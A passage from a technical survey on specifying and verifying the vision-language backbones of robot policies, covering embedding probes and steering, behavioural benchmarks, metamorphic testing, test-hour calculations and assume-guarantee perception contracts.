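A policy may also use a fact only in some circumstances. *Present but Not Remembered* (Liao and Cao, 2026) studied policies that receive the previous camera frame along with the current one. In Octo-Small, a probe could recover part of the previous scene, with an R² of 0.389. Because consecutive frames look much alike, Liao and Cao then subtracted everything that a linear readout of the current frame could predict about the previous one, and probed for the remainder. The best R² across 81 versions of the probe was 0.019, so almost everything the first probe had recovered about the previous scene could be predicted from the current frame.

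They then swapped in history activations from another episode and measured how far the predicted action moved. The swap moved the action significantly more than usual only when they blacked out the current frame completely. Blur and partial occlusion made no significant difference. Even with a blackout, the extra effect had disappeared by layer 6, although the probe still worked in every later layer.

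CronusVLA, a policy with a different design from Octo, relied on history more in normal conditions than during a blackout. Copying history from another episode also pushed CronusVLA's actions towards that episode's actions, but did not do so to a useful degree in Octo.

If a person's hand disappears behind the mug, the previous frame may be the only one that shows it. A probe might well read the hand from that frame, but an assessor could not assume that the arm would slow down, because partial occlusion did not make Octo rely more on the earlier frame. Liao and Cao compared predicted actions without executing them, so it is still unknown how much this matters in a full episode.

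### Steering along a direction

Steering turns a probe into a control. Buurmeijer and colleagues first use a linear probe to estimate a feature from the embeddings. If the estimate is below a required minimum, they add the smallest vector that brings it up to the limit:

$$u=\big(\xi_{\min}-\hat\xi\big)\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

Suppose the probe reads a gripper height of 0.10 metres, the minimum is 0.15 metres, and w has a squared length of 25. The controller adds 0.002 times w to every token, which raises the reading by 0.002 × 25 = 0.05 metres, to the minimum.

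The formula guarantees that the probe will read the new height, but not that the actual height will change to match. In the toy robot, the same controller could set the probe's reading of the distance to the person to any value without slowing the arm. Real policies do respond to steering. Buurmeijer and colleagues report that in closed-loop tests of π0.5, in simulation and on a real arm, steering kept features within their limits more reliably, preserved task performance and added about 1% to the computing time.

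The probe's own direction can nevertheless be the wrong one to push along. Jeong and colleagues argue that a robot differs from a language model here, because a physical quantity depends on what the robot does next. In their formulation, the value of a quantity ψ after the robot executes the action trajectory u from state x is

$$\psi\big(F_{u}(x)\big)=\langle \lambda(x),\gamma_\psi(u)\rangle$$

where F_u(x) is the state that results and λ(x) is the embedding. The probe's direction γ_ψ therefore changes with the planned motion. The direction for steering changes too, with the current state, since the same change in motion can raise a mug in one position and knock it over in another.

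They prove that steering works for an idealised policy. There, a push of strength α makes an action trajectory more likely in proportion to exp(αψ), where ψ is the value that the trajectory leads to. The expected value J then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dJ}{d\alpha}=\mathrm{Var}\big[\psi(F_u(x))\big]\ \ge\ 0$$

A stronger push never moves the quantity the wrong way, because a variance can't be negative. It has no effect if all the available motions lead to the same result.

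Trained policies may not have this form, so Jeong and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on the task with two mugs. They pushed the embedding equally far forwards and backwards along a direction and measured the difference in outcome. A positive difference means the quantity moved as intended. Along the direction of an ordinary probe for the current gripper height, the median effect was −4.2 millimetres. For moving the white mug closer to its plate, the median was −11.3 millimetres.

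One plausible reason is that a probe's direction reflects the situations in which the gripper tends to be high. In the demonstrations, a high gripper is often about to descend, so a signal that the gripper is high could make the policy lower it.

A better steering direction takes the action head into account. Jeong and colleagues calculated how a small change in the embedding would alter the planned motion, and how that motion would alter the quantity. Steering along this direction gave effects of +9.8 and +11.9 millimetres, and across seven quantities it moved the outcome steadily the right way in 138 of 140 states. OpenVLA-OFT has a small head that computes the action in one pass. The same calculation is likely to be harder in π0.5, where it would have to go through the whole action expert and each of its denoising steps.

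The effects also remained modest over longer runs. After 2.4 seconds, the gripper was 11.8 centimetres from the white mug without steering, 9 centimetres away when steered towards it and 20 centimetres away when steered away from it. Steering towards the yellow-and-white mug brought the gripper about 3 centimetres closer to that mug, but the arm still headed for the white one. Steering therefore did not change the choice of object, which is what the policies in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues got wrong.

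### What a probe-based requirement must add

The candidate requirement for the robot with the mug asked that a readout recover the distance to the nearest person within a stated tolerance. The experiments above show that a policy could satisfy it and still ignore the person. The requirement needs a second part, which says that the arm must respond correctly when the readout changes. One version is

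$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\Big(v\big(H(g_{d'}(z(x)))\big)\le v_{\max}(d')\Big)\ \ge\ q$$

Here g_d′ edits the embeddings so that the readout gives a distance d′, H is the part of the policy that produces actions, v is the top speed of the resulting motion, and v_max(d′) is the speed allowed at that distance. If a person is two metres away, an engineer could edit the embeddings so that the readout gives 0.3 metres, then check that the arm slows to, say, 0.25 metres per second.

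The test needs a random edit of the same size as a control. If that slows the arm just as much, the slowing may be a sign of damage from the edit. The engineer should also make the reverse edit in simulation, setting the readout to two metres while a person is close by. If the arm still slows, the distance information is coming from somewhere else, and the readout isn't the quantity to specify.

The edited embeddings should also resemble ones that occur naturally. Grant and colleagues compared their swapped activations with natural ones at layer 16 of the expert, and only 0.4% of the swapped activations fell within the range that covers 95% of natural samples. They note that their random activations were at least as far from the natural ones and did not reproduce the recorded task. This defends their conclusion about direction well, but an assessor would still want to know how the robot responds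 to embeddings it will encounter in practice.

The domain D matters more here than it did for the probe alone, because whether a policy uses information varies more than whether the information is present. The policies followed the instruction when the scene left the task open and mostly ignored it when the scene suggested a task. Octo drew more on the previous frame only when it lost the current one entirely. The test set therefore has to include scenes in which the person's presence conflicts with the usual motion, such as a hand resting where the robot normally puts the mug. A given q requires the same number of independent episodes as in the probe's own test.

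No study has met this standard. Buurmeijer and colleagues come closest, since they set a target range for a measurable feature and tested the effect in closed loop on a real arm. But their tests on a benchmark and one robot set-up don't cover an operating domain, and they showed better compliance with a limit without establishing a rate of compliance. Jeong and colleagues checked the direction of the effect most carefully, on 20 states per quantity in a single task. Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 episodes, but their hardware tests cover one policy and one pair of tasks, and they changed the choice of task rather than a distance with a tolerance. None of these experiments tested whether a robot slows down because its embeddings show that a person is near.

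## What do behavioural tests establish about a backbone?

An engineer can also judge the backbone by its behaviour, without interpreting its embeddings. She can ask the backbone visual questions on its own, compare its embeddings for related images, or test the whole robot. These tests are easier to run than edits to a network's activations, and developers already publish many of the results. They could substitute for the missing specification if good results reliably showed that a backbone would do its job inside a robot.

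### Do question-answering scores predict control?

Model cards report how well a vision-language model answers questions about images. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability carries over to robots by building policies from nine open backbones with the same minimal head. They appended one learned token to the image and instruction, and a small network turned that token's final hidden state into an action chunk. The head increased the parameter count by less than 1%, so differences between the policies should come mostly from the backbones. Every policy received one camera image and no joint readings, and all its weights were trainable.

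The team used three simulators. Calvin scores a policy by how many of five tasks it completes in a row in a scene that was not in its training data. The SimplerEnv and LIBERO figures are success rates. The table shows five of the nine backbones.

| Backbone | Parameters in the policy | Calvin | SimplerEnv | LIBERO, longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.096 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
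| Qwen3VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.142 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 billion | 3.506 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.035 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3VL-30B | 31.1 billion | 4.075 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

In tests of nine backbones, Zhang and colleagues found that those better at answering questions also made better policies on Calvin, but found no apparent correlation on SimplerEnv or LIBERO. KosMos-2, the smallest backbone, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv. Qwen3VL-30B, the largest, came last on SimplerEnv.

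The exact order of the backbones on SimplerEnv is uncertain. Each score comes from 96 trials, so the 15.6-point gap between KosMos-2 and Qwen3VL-30B, the highest and lowest of nine results, has a standard error of about 7 points. KosMos-2's lead also comes from one task, stacking cubes, where it succeeded in 29.2% of trials and no Qwen model succeeded at all. On the other three tasks it averaged 70.8%, against 77.8% for Qwen3VL-8B. With so few backbones and so much noise, a weak correlation with question-answering scores could have gone unnoticed, but an assessor would need a strong one to rely on those scores.

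To check whether the questions are too general, Zhang and colleagues tried backbones with extra training on tasks closer to a robot's work, such as pointing at a location or judging the distance between objects. None of the seven modified backbones made a better policy on Calvin than the original, even though one of the data sets improved pointing by about 20% and another improved answers about robot trajectories by 60%.

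Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *VLANeXt Family* that stronger backbones generally helped. They tested on one LIBERO suite and on the corresponding part of *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a harder version that changes the camera position, lighting, wording and other conditions.

| Backbone | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 69.8% | 18.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2 with a separate vision encoder | 80.0% | 45.0% |
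| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.0% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95.8% | 64.8% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because their own policy module is much larger, with 12 transformer layers, and can make better use of a strong backbone. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it. If they are right, a backbone's value depends on the policy module attached to it, and no score for the backbone alone could measure it. Vision-language ability alone also doesn't explain their ranking, because LLaMA 3.2, which doesn't natively accept images, beat PaliGemma, which does.

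There is good evidence that the choice of backbone weights can make a policy better or worse. In *Beyond Data Scaling*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-4B further training on data from several kinds of robot. They then discarded the heads used in that training, attached a new one and fine-tuned the policy. For comparison, they fine-tuned a policy built on the original backbone, with the same head, data and training budget. The new weights, which they call VLAct, raised results by 7.6 to 21.4 points depending on the benchmark. On LIBERO-Plus, success rose from 75.0% to 82.6%. However, the comparison doesn't identify a property that an integrator could have measured in the backbone beforehand.

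### The tested model is not the one in the robot

Question-answering scores also measure the backbone before developers adapt it. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by freezing the vision encoder, so that the policy had to use the released model's visual features. PaliGemma-1's score on Calvin fell from 3.506 to 0.495, and Qwen2.5VL-7B's fell from 4.057 to 2.823. Freezing the word embeddings made almost no difference. In these policies, the visual features had to change for the robot to work well.

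Zhang and colleagues tested whether the encoder only needs to get used to simulated images. They first trained Qwen3VL-4B to predict robot actions from photographs of a real robot, then built a policy with the vision encoder frozen and ran it in the SimplerEnv simulator. The success rate was 27.6% without the extra training, 28.0% when the encoder had stayed fixed during that training, and 45.7% when the encoder had been free to change. Because the extra images were all real, practice with simulated images can't explain the gain. Features that suit answering questions about images apparently lack some of what motor control needs.

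### Asking models about collisions

A safety assessor would care more about whether the model can recognise an impending collision than about how it handles general questions. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on clips of a robot and a person moving around together in simulated homes. Each clip consists of three moments, and the model has to decide whether the robot is safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In another task, it has to warn of a collision up to about a second ahead.

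Wang and colleagues scored the answers with Macro-F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and weights the three classes equally. The best model scored 56% on the current state and 51% on warnings, while a human expert who saw all the camera views scored 74% and 75%. Contact between the robot and its surroundings was the hardest to recognise, with an average accuracy of 21.5%, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. The expert also did worst on contact, partly because no camera showed the robot's whole body.

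False alarms were also common, and a robot that stopped for each one would get little done. When the person was close but no collision followed, GPT-5.5 with all the camera views raised an alarm in 74% of clips, compared with 22% for the expert.

The researchers repeated the test on real recordings of people walking near a mobile robot. The recordings contained no collisions, so the model had to decide whether a person was within one metre. GPT-5.5 was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Its answers agreed with its own distance estimates in 49 of 50 clips, but those estimates correlated only weakly (0.24) with the measured distances. Its errors therefore came mainly from misperceiving distance rather than from drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

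These results are a good reason not to use such a model as the only safety monitor, although newer models may do better. The results are weaker evidence about a backbone in a robot policy, because a policy could learn to keep its arm away from people without being able to answer questions about them. It could also answer correctly and still hit someone, just as the policies in the object-substitution tests encoded the named object but reached for another.

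### Comparing embeddings without labels

An engineer can also test the embeddings without labels, much as Hu and colleagues checked whether a classifier's answer stayed the same on altered images. Software testers call this metamorphic testing, which means checking a relation between a program's outputs for related inputs. For example, the embeddings of the mug scene should stay nearly the same when someone dims the kitchen lamp, but change when someone moves the mug.

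"Nearly the same" needs a scale. A common choice is to divide the average shift caused by an alteration T by the average distance between unrelated images x and y:

$$r_T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,d\big(z(x),\,z(T(x))\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,d\big(z(x),\,z(y)\big)}$$

where z(x) is the embedding and d is the cosine distance. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, measured this for Qwen3-VL-2B on thousands of images with multiple-choice questions. Sliding the image sideways or up and down gave 4.1%, rotating it gave 8.8%, and adding text such as "Answer is X" gave 77.7%. The model often kept the same answer while its embedding moved, so a test of answers alone would have missed the shift. Even so, at least one alteration changed the answer for 37.6% of images. Larger models were no steadier. The added text changed 19.2% of answers from the 2-billion-parameter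 model and 27.0% from the 4-billion-parameter one.

The 77.7% figure probably overstates how much the model's representation of the scene changed. Wani and colleagues took that embedding from the model's freely generated answer, so part of the shift reflects different wording. The model may also have processed the added text as an instruction, since empty boxes of the same shape changed only 4.3% of answers.

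Which changes are irrelevant also depends on the task. Sliding a picture sideways doesn't affect whether it contains a mug, but it changes the mug's position, which matters to a robot arm, so an embedding that stayed the same would be wrong. *The Right Future for Action* (2026) avoids this problem by rendering the same simulated scene with different textures and lighting, so that every object stays in place. It reports that, among policies trained to predict features from different vision models, the one that used V-JEPA 2 shifted least under all seven alterations tested.

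Even a change that should not affect the motion may need to affect the embeddings. A robot told to fetch the red mug needs its backbone to preserve colour. Similarly, for policies that predict future video as well as actions, *PICA-WAM* (2026) requires the part that produces actions to be invariant to changes in appearance, but exempts the video part because it needs appearance to predict the next frames. If a backbone serves both purposes, an engineer would have to know which parts of the embeddings the action expert relies on before requiring those parts to stay unchanged.

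#### Testing for sensitivity

A backbone that produced the same embeddings for every image would pass all tests of invariance. The engineer therefore also needs changes that matter. She could photograph the mug on its own, then with the lamp dimmed, then with a person's hand beside it, and require that

$$d\big(z(x),\,z(x_{\text{hand}})\big) > d\big(z(x),\,z(x_{\text{lamp}})\big)$$

This is a better comparison than one with unrelated images, which differ in almost everything. A shift of 4% on Wani and colleagues' scale could be large, since the hand might shift the embedding by only 2%.

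The inequality measures the size of a shift, not whether the head responds to it, so it still isn't a safety requirement. A trained policy can also react to a change that preserves everything it needs. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that rewording an instruction shifts the features systematically, in a way that can be separated from the task's meaning, yet the policy's actions still change. Moving the camera may have a similar effect. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) cites evidence that this shifts the vision encoder's embeddings enough to disrupt the policy that uses them.

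### Choosing a tolerance

Metamorphic tests need a limit on how much change is acceptable, and so far researchers have mostly based it on what their systems already do. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, applied such tests to the motions of five simulated policies. They started from 1,864 successful episodes and reran each with five alterations. Substituting a synonym in the instruction, changing the brightness or adding an object away from the target should leave the path of the gripper almost unchanged:

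$$d_F(\tau,\tau') \le \delta$$

Here τ and τ′ are the paths before and after the alteration, and d_F is the Fréchet distance, roughly the largest gap between two paths when someone traces both from start to finish. Negating the instruction should change the path by at least δ. If the target object moves by Δp, the change in the path should be roughly proportional:

$$\alpha\lVert\Delta p\rVert \le d_F(\tau,\tau') \le \beta\lVert\Delta p\rVert$$

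These relations need no labels, and they exposed problems that a check of the final state misses, including collisions and unstable motion in episodes that counted as successes. But Valle and colleagues set δ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres because these were about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. At these thresholds, 7,182 (77%), 4,510 (48%) and 2,300 (25%) of the 9,320 altered episodes were violations, close to the 80%, 50% and 20% that the choice of percentiles would produce by itself. The rates are useful for comparing policies and alterations, but not for judging whether any policy is good enough.

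A justified tolerance would be based on the consequences of a deviation. If a planned path passes 5 centimetres from a person's hand, a deviation of 20 centimetres is unacceptable however common it is. To derive a limit for the embeddings, an engineer could record how far each alteration shifts the embedding and the gripper, then look for an embedding distance below which the gripper never deviated by more than, for example, 1 centimetre. That tolerance would have a physical basis, but it would apply only to the action expert and alterations tested. It might also be too tight to be useful if some small shifts in the embedding cause large deviations of the gripper.

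### Testing the whole robot

Most of these difficulties disappear when the engineer tests the complete policy, because its output is a motion that she can measure in metres and newtons.

LIBERO-Plus measures how well a policy performs under seven kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97.1% of episodes on the original LIBERO and in 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus. Its success rate is 93.3% with a new background but 31.9% with a different starting position of the arm. Later policies are more robust. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall for its own policy, 2.1 points above π0.5. A developer can use the results for each kind of change to decide which conditions to exclude from the operating domain.

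A successful episode may still be unsafe. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, rescored existing simulated tasks against limits on contact force, joint torque, the tilt of a held object, the displacement of nearby objects and other quantities. They took the limits from safety standards, hardware ratings and similar references, not from the behaviour of the policies. For a force limit of 200 newtons, the safety margin of an episode is

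$$\rho = \min_t\,\big(200 - F(t)\big)$$

where F(t) is the contact force at time t. A peak of 201 newtons gives a margin of −1 and a peak of 500 newtons gives −300. Both count as unsafe, but a separate severity score distinguishes them. It rises from 0 at the limit to 1 at 400 newtons, so the two episodes score 0.005 and 1.

Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO episodes, but each broke at least one applicable limit in 18% to 28% of its episodes. In RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe. These rates depend on the limits, and the simulator smooths out brief impacts, so they are not estimates of injury risk. The simulated scenes contain no people, and Fan and colleagues use the 200-newton value, which is based on a standard for human-robot contact, only as a proxy.

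In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy stops when a familiar motion becomes dangerous. They built matched pairs of scenes that need the same skill, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. A policy may fail at the dangerous task because it is clumsy, so they also recorded whether it approached the object and reached the point just before the harm. In simulation, π0 reached that point in 80% of its attempts at the power socket and 78% at the harmless slot.

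On a real arm, π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones, which used harmless stand-ins. Training it on demonstrations of refusal reduced its completion rate on the dangerous tasks to 0.4%, with little change on the safe ones (47.4%). In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs where the safe and dangerous instructions were easy to confuse.

### Why a failure cannot be assigned to the backbone

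When π0 pushes an object into the socket, the backbone may have failed to represent the danger, or it may have represented the danger and the action expert did not use that information. Chen and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that training on actions can suppress safety knowledge the backbone already has, or leave it unused. As evidence, they report that Qwen3-VL-32B, when asked to judge the scenes, recognised every electrical and fire hazard, although it missed all the hazards to property. Because π0 uses PaliGemma instead, this result shows that a vision-language backbone can have such knowledge but does not establish that π0's backbone had it.

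If the backbone produced identical embeddings for two matched scenes, no action expert could tell them apart, and the backbone would be at fault. In practice the instructions contain different words, so the embeddings will differ, and the engineer must still determine whether the expert can use the difference.

Many benchmarks check only the final state. According to *MANGO* (2026), such tests reduce different kinds of failure to the same outcome. For example, a robot that never finds the mug and one that finds it but drops it are both recorded only as failures.

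When engineers swap parts of a robot policy to locate a fault, the result depends on the rest of the system. Wu and colleagues kept the backbone and replaced a small policy head with a larger module, which raised success on LIBERO from 30.2% to 64.4%. They later added a wrist camera to a policy that had seen only a fixed view, and success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 56.2% to 80.5%. Under changes of camera position, the added view raised success from 11.8% to 64.9%, so an engineer who had seen only the lower score might well have wrongly blamed the backbone.

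Swapping backbones is no more conclusive, because the result depends on the action head. Yang and colleagues found that a backbone trained with one kind of action head worked well with a new head of that kind and poorly with two other kinds. Suppose backbone A succeeds in 90% of episodes with head 1 and 50% with head 2, while backbone B succeeds in 60% and 70%. A is better with head 1 and B is better with head 2, so neither backbone has a success rate independent of the head. Yang and colleagues reduced this dependence by training VLAct with three heads at once, which is a promising way to make a backbone more reusable.

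Some failures may not be due to the policy either. In one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every policy exceeded a safety limit. The task may require the contact that exceeds the limit, or the limit may be unsuitable for the task.

### How much testing would be enough?

Suppose an assessor wants evidence that the robot causes fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for safety integrity level 2 in IEC 61508 for a function in continuous use. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the team needs

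$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

For a λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, this is about 3 million hours (342 years) of continuous running without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours (541 years).

A thousand robots could collect 3 million hours in 125 days. All of them would need to run the same weights, and an update would restart the count unless the team could show that the old hours still applied. The hours must also be representative. Robots that work at night in empty kitchens provide almost no evidence about how they behave when a person reaches across the table.

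Current benchmarks are far smaller. Fan and colleagues ran 800 LIBERO episodes per policy. If a policy had completed all 800 safely, they could have claimed an unsafe rate below about 0.37% per episode. At one episode a minute, that limit is 0.22 failures an hour, about 225,000 times the target.

A team needs much less testing if it knows which situations are dangerous. Suppose the robot can hurt someone only when a hand rests where it is about to put the mug, and that this happens once in a thousand hours. A target rate of one failure per million hours then allows one failure per thousand such encounters, which the team can stage. Testing for that rate takes 2,995 independent encounters without a failure, the same number as for a probe with p = 0.999, and a test laboratory could manage that. The reduction depends on knowing that no other situation is dangerous and how often this one occurs,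 and the tests can't establish either. If the team has overlooked a second hazard, the staged encounters provide no evidence about it.

### Is behaviour across a stated domain specification enough?

For a single policy with frozen weights in one kind of robot, there is a strong argument that the embeddings need no specification if the robot behaves safely throughout its operating domain. An assessor can state limits on force, speed and distance and treat the backbone as part of the implementation. SMIRK's specification, for example, covers only the pedestrian detector's output.

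But those limits must come from a source other than the tests. Fan and colleagues took theirs from outside sources, so they could classify a fifth of a successful policy's episodes as unsafe. If they had treated the observed behaviour as the specification, the same episodes would have been correct by definition. Valle and colleagues' percentile thresholds have a milder form of this problem. A record of behaviour also can't establish what is correct in an untested scene, whereas a requirement such as "stay below 0.25 metres per second when a person is within half a metre" applies there too.

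Whole-robot tests against external limits are a legitimate way to verify a policy if there are enough of them. They don't give the backbone a specification, because the limits apply to the robot's motion and the results apply only to the tested combination of backbone, action expert, cameras and training. A company that moves a tested backbone to a robot with a different action expert therefore has to run the whole-robot tests again. Behavioural tests of the backbone are still useful for choosing between candidates and for detecting that an update has changed something.

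## Can a contract be derived from what the controller needs?

A limit on the whole robot, such as a minimum distance from people, can come from a standard or a hazard analysis. An engineer can then use that limit and the way the controller responds to its inputs to calculate how accurate those inputs must be. If this worked for embeddings, the backbone would have a requirement based on a hazard, unlike a rule such as "coordinate 1,007 below 3". Contract-based design provides the mathematics for this derivation.

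### Contracts and the missing component

An assume-guarantee contract consists of assumptions A and guarantees G. Both are sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is one possible history of a component's inputs and outputs. According to the definition that Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017) use in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, a component M satisfies the contract when

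$$\mathrm{Beh}(M)\cap A\subseteq G$$

where Beh(M) contains everything M can do. Suppose a distance sensor's contract assumes daylight and guarantees an error below 5 centimetres. A reading that is wrong by a metre at night doesn't violate the contract, because the assumption doesn't hold.

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A component that satisfies the first contract can then replace one that satisfied the second, and the safety argument for the rest of the system still holds. This would be useful for a backbone because its weights change with each adaptation.

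Composition derives a system's guarantees from the contracts of its parts. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two buffers in series. The first accepts an input i of up to 2 and guarantees an output o no larger than i. The second accepts an o of up to 1 and guarantees an output o′ no larger than o. Together they guarantee o′ ≤ i, but only for i ≤ 1, because the second buffer can't accept more than 1.

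The quotient runs this calculation in reverse. Given a contract (A, G) for the system and a contract (A′, G′) for the component the team already has, it gives the least demanding contract for the missing component:

$$\Big(A\cap(\overline{A'}\cup G'),\ \ (A'\cap G)\cup\overline{A}\cup(A'\cap\overline{G'})\Big)$$

A bar means "everything outside the set". The missing component may assume whatever the system assumes, and also that the existing component meets its guarantee. When both assumptions hold, the missing component must achieve the system's guarantee and keep the existing component's assumption true.

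#### A requirement for a pedestrian detector

Incer and colleagues built a tool, also called Pacti, that computes quotients, and used it on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The car-level contract sets a minimum probability P of behaving safely when a pedestrian is on the crosswalk, for distances d between 1 and 10. The controller's contract gives P in terms of the detector's true positive rate TP, the fraction of pedestrians it recognises:

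$$P\ge 0.99(1-0.1d), \qquad P\ge 1.58\,TP-0.622 \ \text{ if } TP\ge 0.6$$

The car meets its requirement if the controller's guaranteed probability is at least as high as the required one. Solving for TP gives

$$TP\ \ge\ \frac{0.99(1-0.1d)+0.622}{1.58}\ \approx\ 1.02-0.063d$$

The detector must therefore recognise about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 and 71% at a distance of 5. Beyond a distance of about 6.7, the controller's minimum of 60% is the stricter limit.

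This figure follows from a requirement on the car, unlike SMIRK's 93%, which its developers borrowed from an example. However, the car-level requirement is only an illustration. It allows an 89% probability of safe behaviour at a distance of 1 and sets no minimum at 10, and a requirement derived from it can't be stricter.

The calculation also relies on a variable that appears in both contracts, the true positive rate. To derive a requirement for a backbone in the same way, an engineer would need a contract for the action expert written in terms of embeddings, and action experts don't come with one.

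### Perception contracts

A perception contract M specifies, for each true state x, the set M(x) of outputs that a perception component may produce. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give two conditions:

$$\text{conformance:}\quad h(x,e)\in M(x)\ \ \text{for all } x\in R,\ e\in E$$

$$\text{correctness:}\quad f(x,g(y))\in R\ \ \text{for all } x\in R,\ y\in M(x)$$

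Here h is the perception component, e is an environmental condition such as fog, g is the controller, f gives the next physical state, and R is a set of safe states. If the robot starts in R, conformance puts the perceived value in M(x), and correctness then keeps the next state in R. The same argument applies at every later step. A larger M(x) makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove.

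The first condition concerns only the learned component and the second only the controller and the physics, so engineers can check them separately. They usually prove correctness and estimate conformance from samples. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to an aircraft landing by camera from 2,300 metres out and a drone flying through gates. Its algorithm narrows the range of environmental conditions until it proves the system safe or finds a counterexample. It found conditions under which each system is safe, as well as conditions, such as a low sun, that could make the vision-based control unsafe.

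For the sampled part, they use a standard inequality. If a fraction p̂ of n samples conforms, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate p satisfies

$$p\ \ge\ \hat p-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A gap of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 14,979 samples. That is more than necessary when every sample conforms, since 299 independent successes support a rate of at least 99% at the same confidence. The inequality requires a contract fixed before sampling, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, so an assessor should ask for a fresh set.

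Miao and colleagues show how much safety depends on conformance. They simulated a car following another in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but 45 were unsafe with two learned detectors. They then used the contract in reverse. A learned model listed the true states that could have produced each perceived value, and the car acted on the riskiest one. This made 33 of the 45 safe and added only 2.8% to the driving time. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes missing from the list, so the theorem's condition did not hold. On test data, the list included the true state 91.2% of the time. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) similarly maps a perceived value to its possible error so that the controller can compensate.

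*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines computer-checked proofs, simulation tests and stated assumptions in one argument. Its example is an emergency-braking system that takes the median of three distances, from a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned model. If the radar and laser are both within tolerance, the median is too, whatever the camera model outputs. The manufacturers' guarantees for the radar and laser cover 35% of the conditions, so the tool could do all its testing on the other 65%. After eight hours, the lower bound on the probability of keeping a safe distance was 94.59%, compared with 91.55% from testing the car as a whole. For a drone, the bounds were 99.81% and 99.61%.

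These bounds apply to a simulator, and the manufacturers' guarantees are hypothetical. The camera has no contract of its own. The tool's advantage comes from conditions in which the learned component doesn't matter, and a camera-only VLA policy has no such conditions. Combining components weakens the bound. If two contracts hold with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the tool can guarantee only that both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. For ten components at 99% each, that lower bound would be 90%.

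### Working out a stopping distance

Suppose the robot with the mug must stop at least 0.30 metres from a person. It travels 0.10 metres while braking, and it starts to brake when the estimated distance falls to 0.60 metres. If the estimate is too high by e, the true distance at that moment is 0.60 − e, so the robot is safe when

$$0.60-e-0.10\ \ge\ 0.30 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e\le 0.20$$

The perception contract for a true distance d and an estimate d̂ is then

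$$M(d)=\{\hat d:\ \hat d\le d+0.20\}$$

This requirement sets no lower limit on the estimate, because an underestimate only makes the robot stop early. A component that always output zero would satisfy it, and the robot would never move. The team would need another requirement to make the robot useful.

This contract is stricter than safety requires. When the person is 2 metres away, an estimate of 5 metres does no harm. The least demanding contract requires an estimate of at most 0.60 metres whenever the true distance is 0.40 metres or less. An engineer might still prefer the uniform error limit of 0.20 metres because she can test it at any distance.

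The calculation also assumes that the robot always has a fresh estimate. If the gap closes at speed v and the longest time between estimates is T, the limit becomes

$$e\le 0.20-vT$$

Deriving a contract from the controller can also reveal a problem that better perception would not solve. If an arm approaches a stationary person at 0.25 metres per second and takes one estimate per one-second action chunk, the limit on the estimate's error is −0.05 metres. Even a perfect estimate would not meet that limit, so the robot has to brake earlier or take estimates more often. With five estimates a second, the limit is 0.15 metres.

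### Moving the limit onto embeddings

To apply this limit to an embedding z, the engineer needs a readout r(z), such as a linear probe for the distance to the nearest person. The contract becomes

$$M_z(d)=\{z:\ r(z)\le d+0.20\}$$

Like the earlier probe-based requirement, this one has a unit and keeps its meaning when the coordinates change, but its tolerance now comes from a hazard. The tolerance of 0.20 metres is generous compared with the few centimetres of error that probes achieved for objects named in the instruction, although those results don't cover people.

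Proving the robot safe is difficult because the contract restricts the embedding along only one direction. The engineer must show that the action expert brakes for every embedding with a readout of 0.60 metres or less, whatever else the embedding contains. The toy robot's head ignores the distance, so the robot can satisfy the contract and still move at any speed.

What would make the proof possible is an expert whose speed depends on the readout in a known way:

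$$v\big(H(z)\big)\le k\big(r(z)\big) \quad \text{for every } z$$

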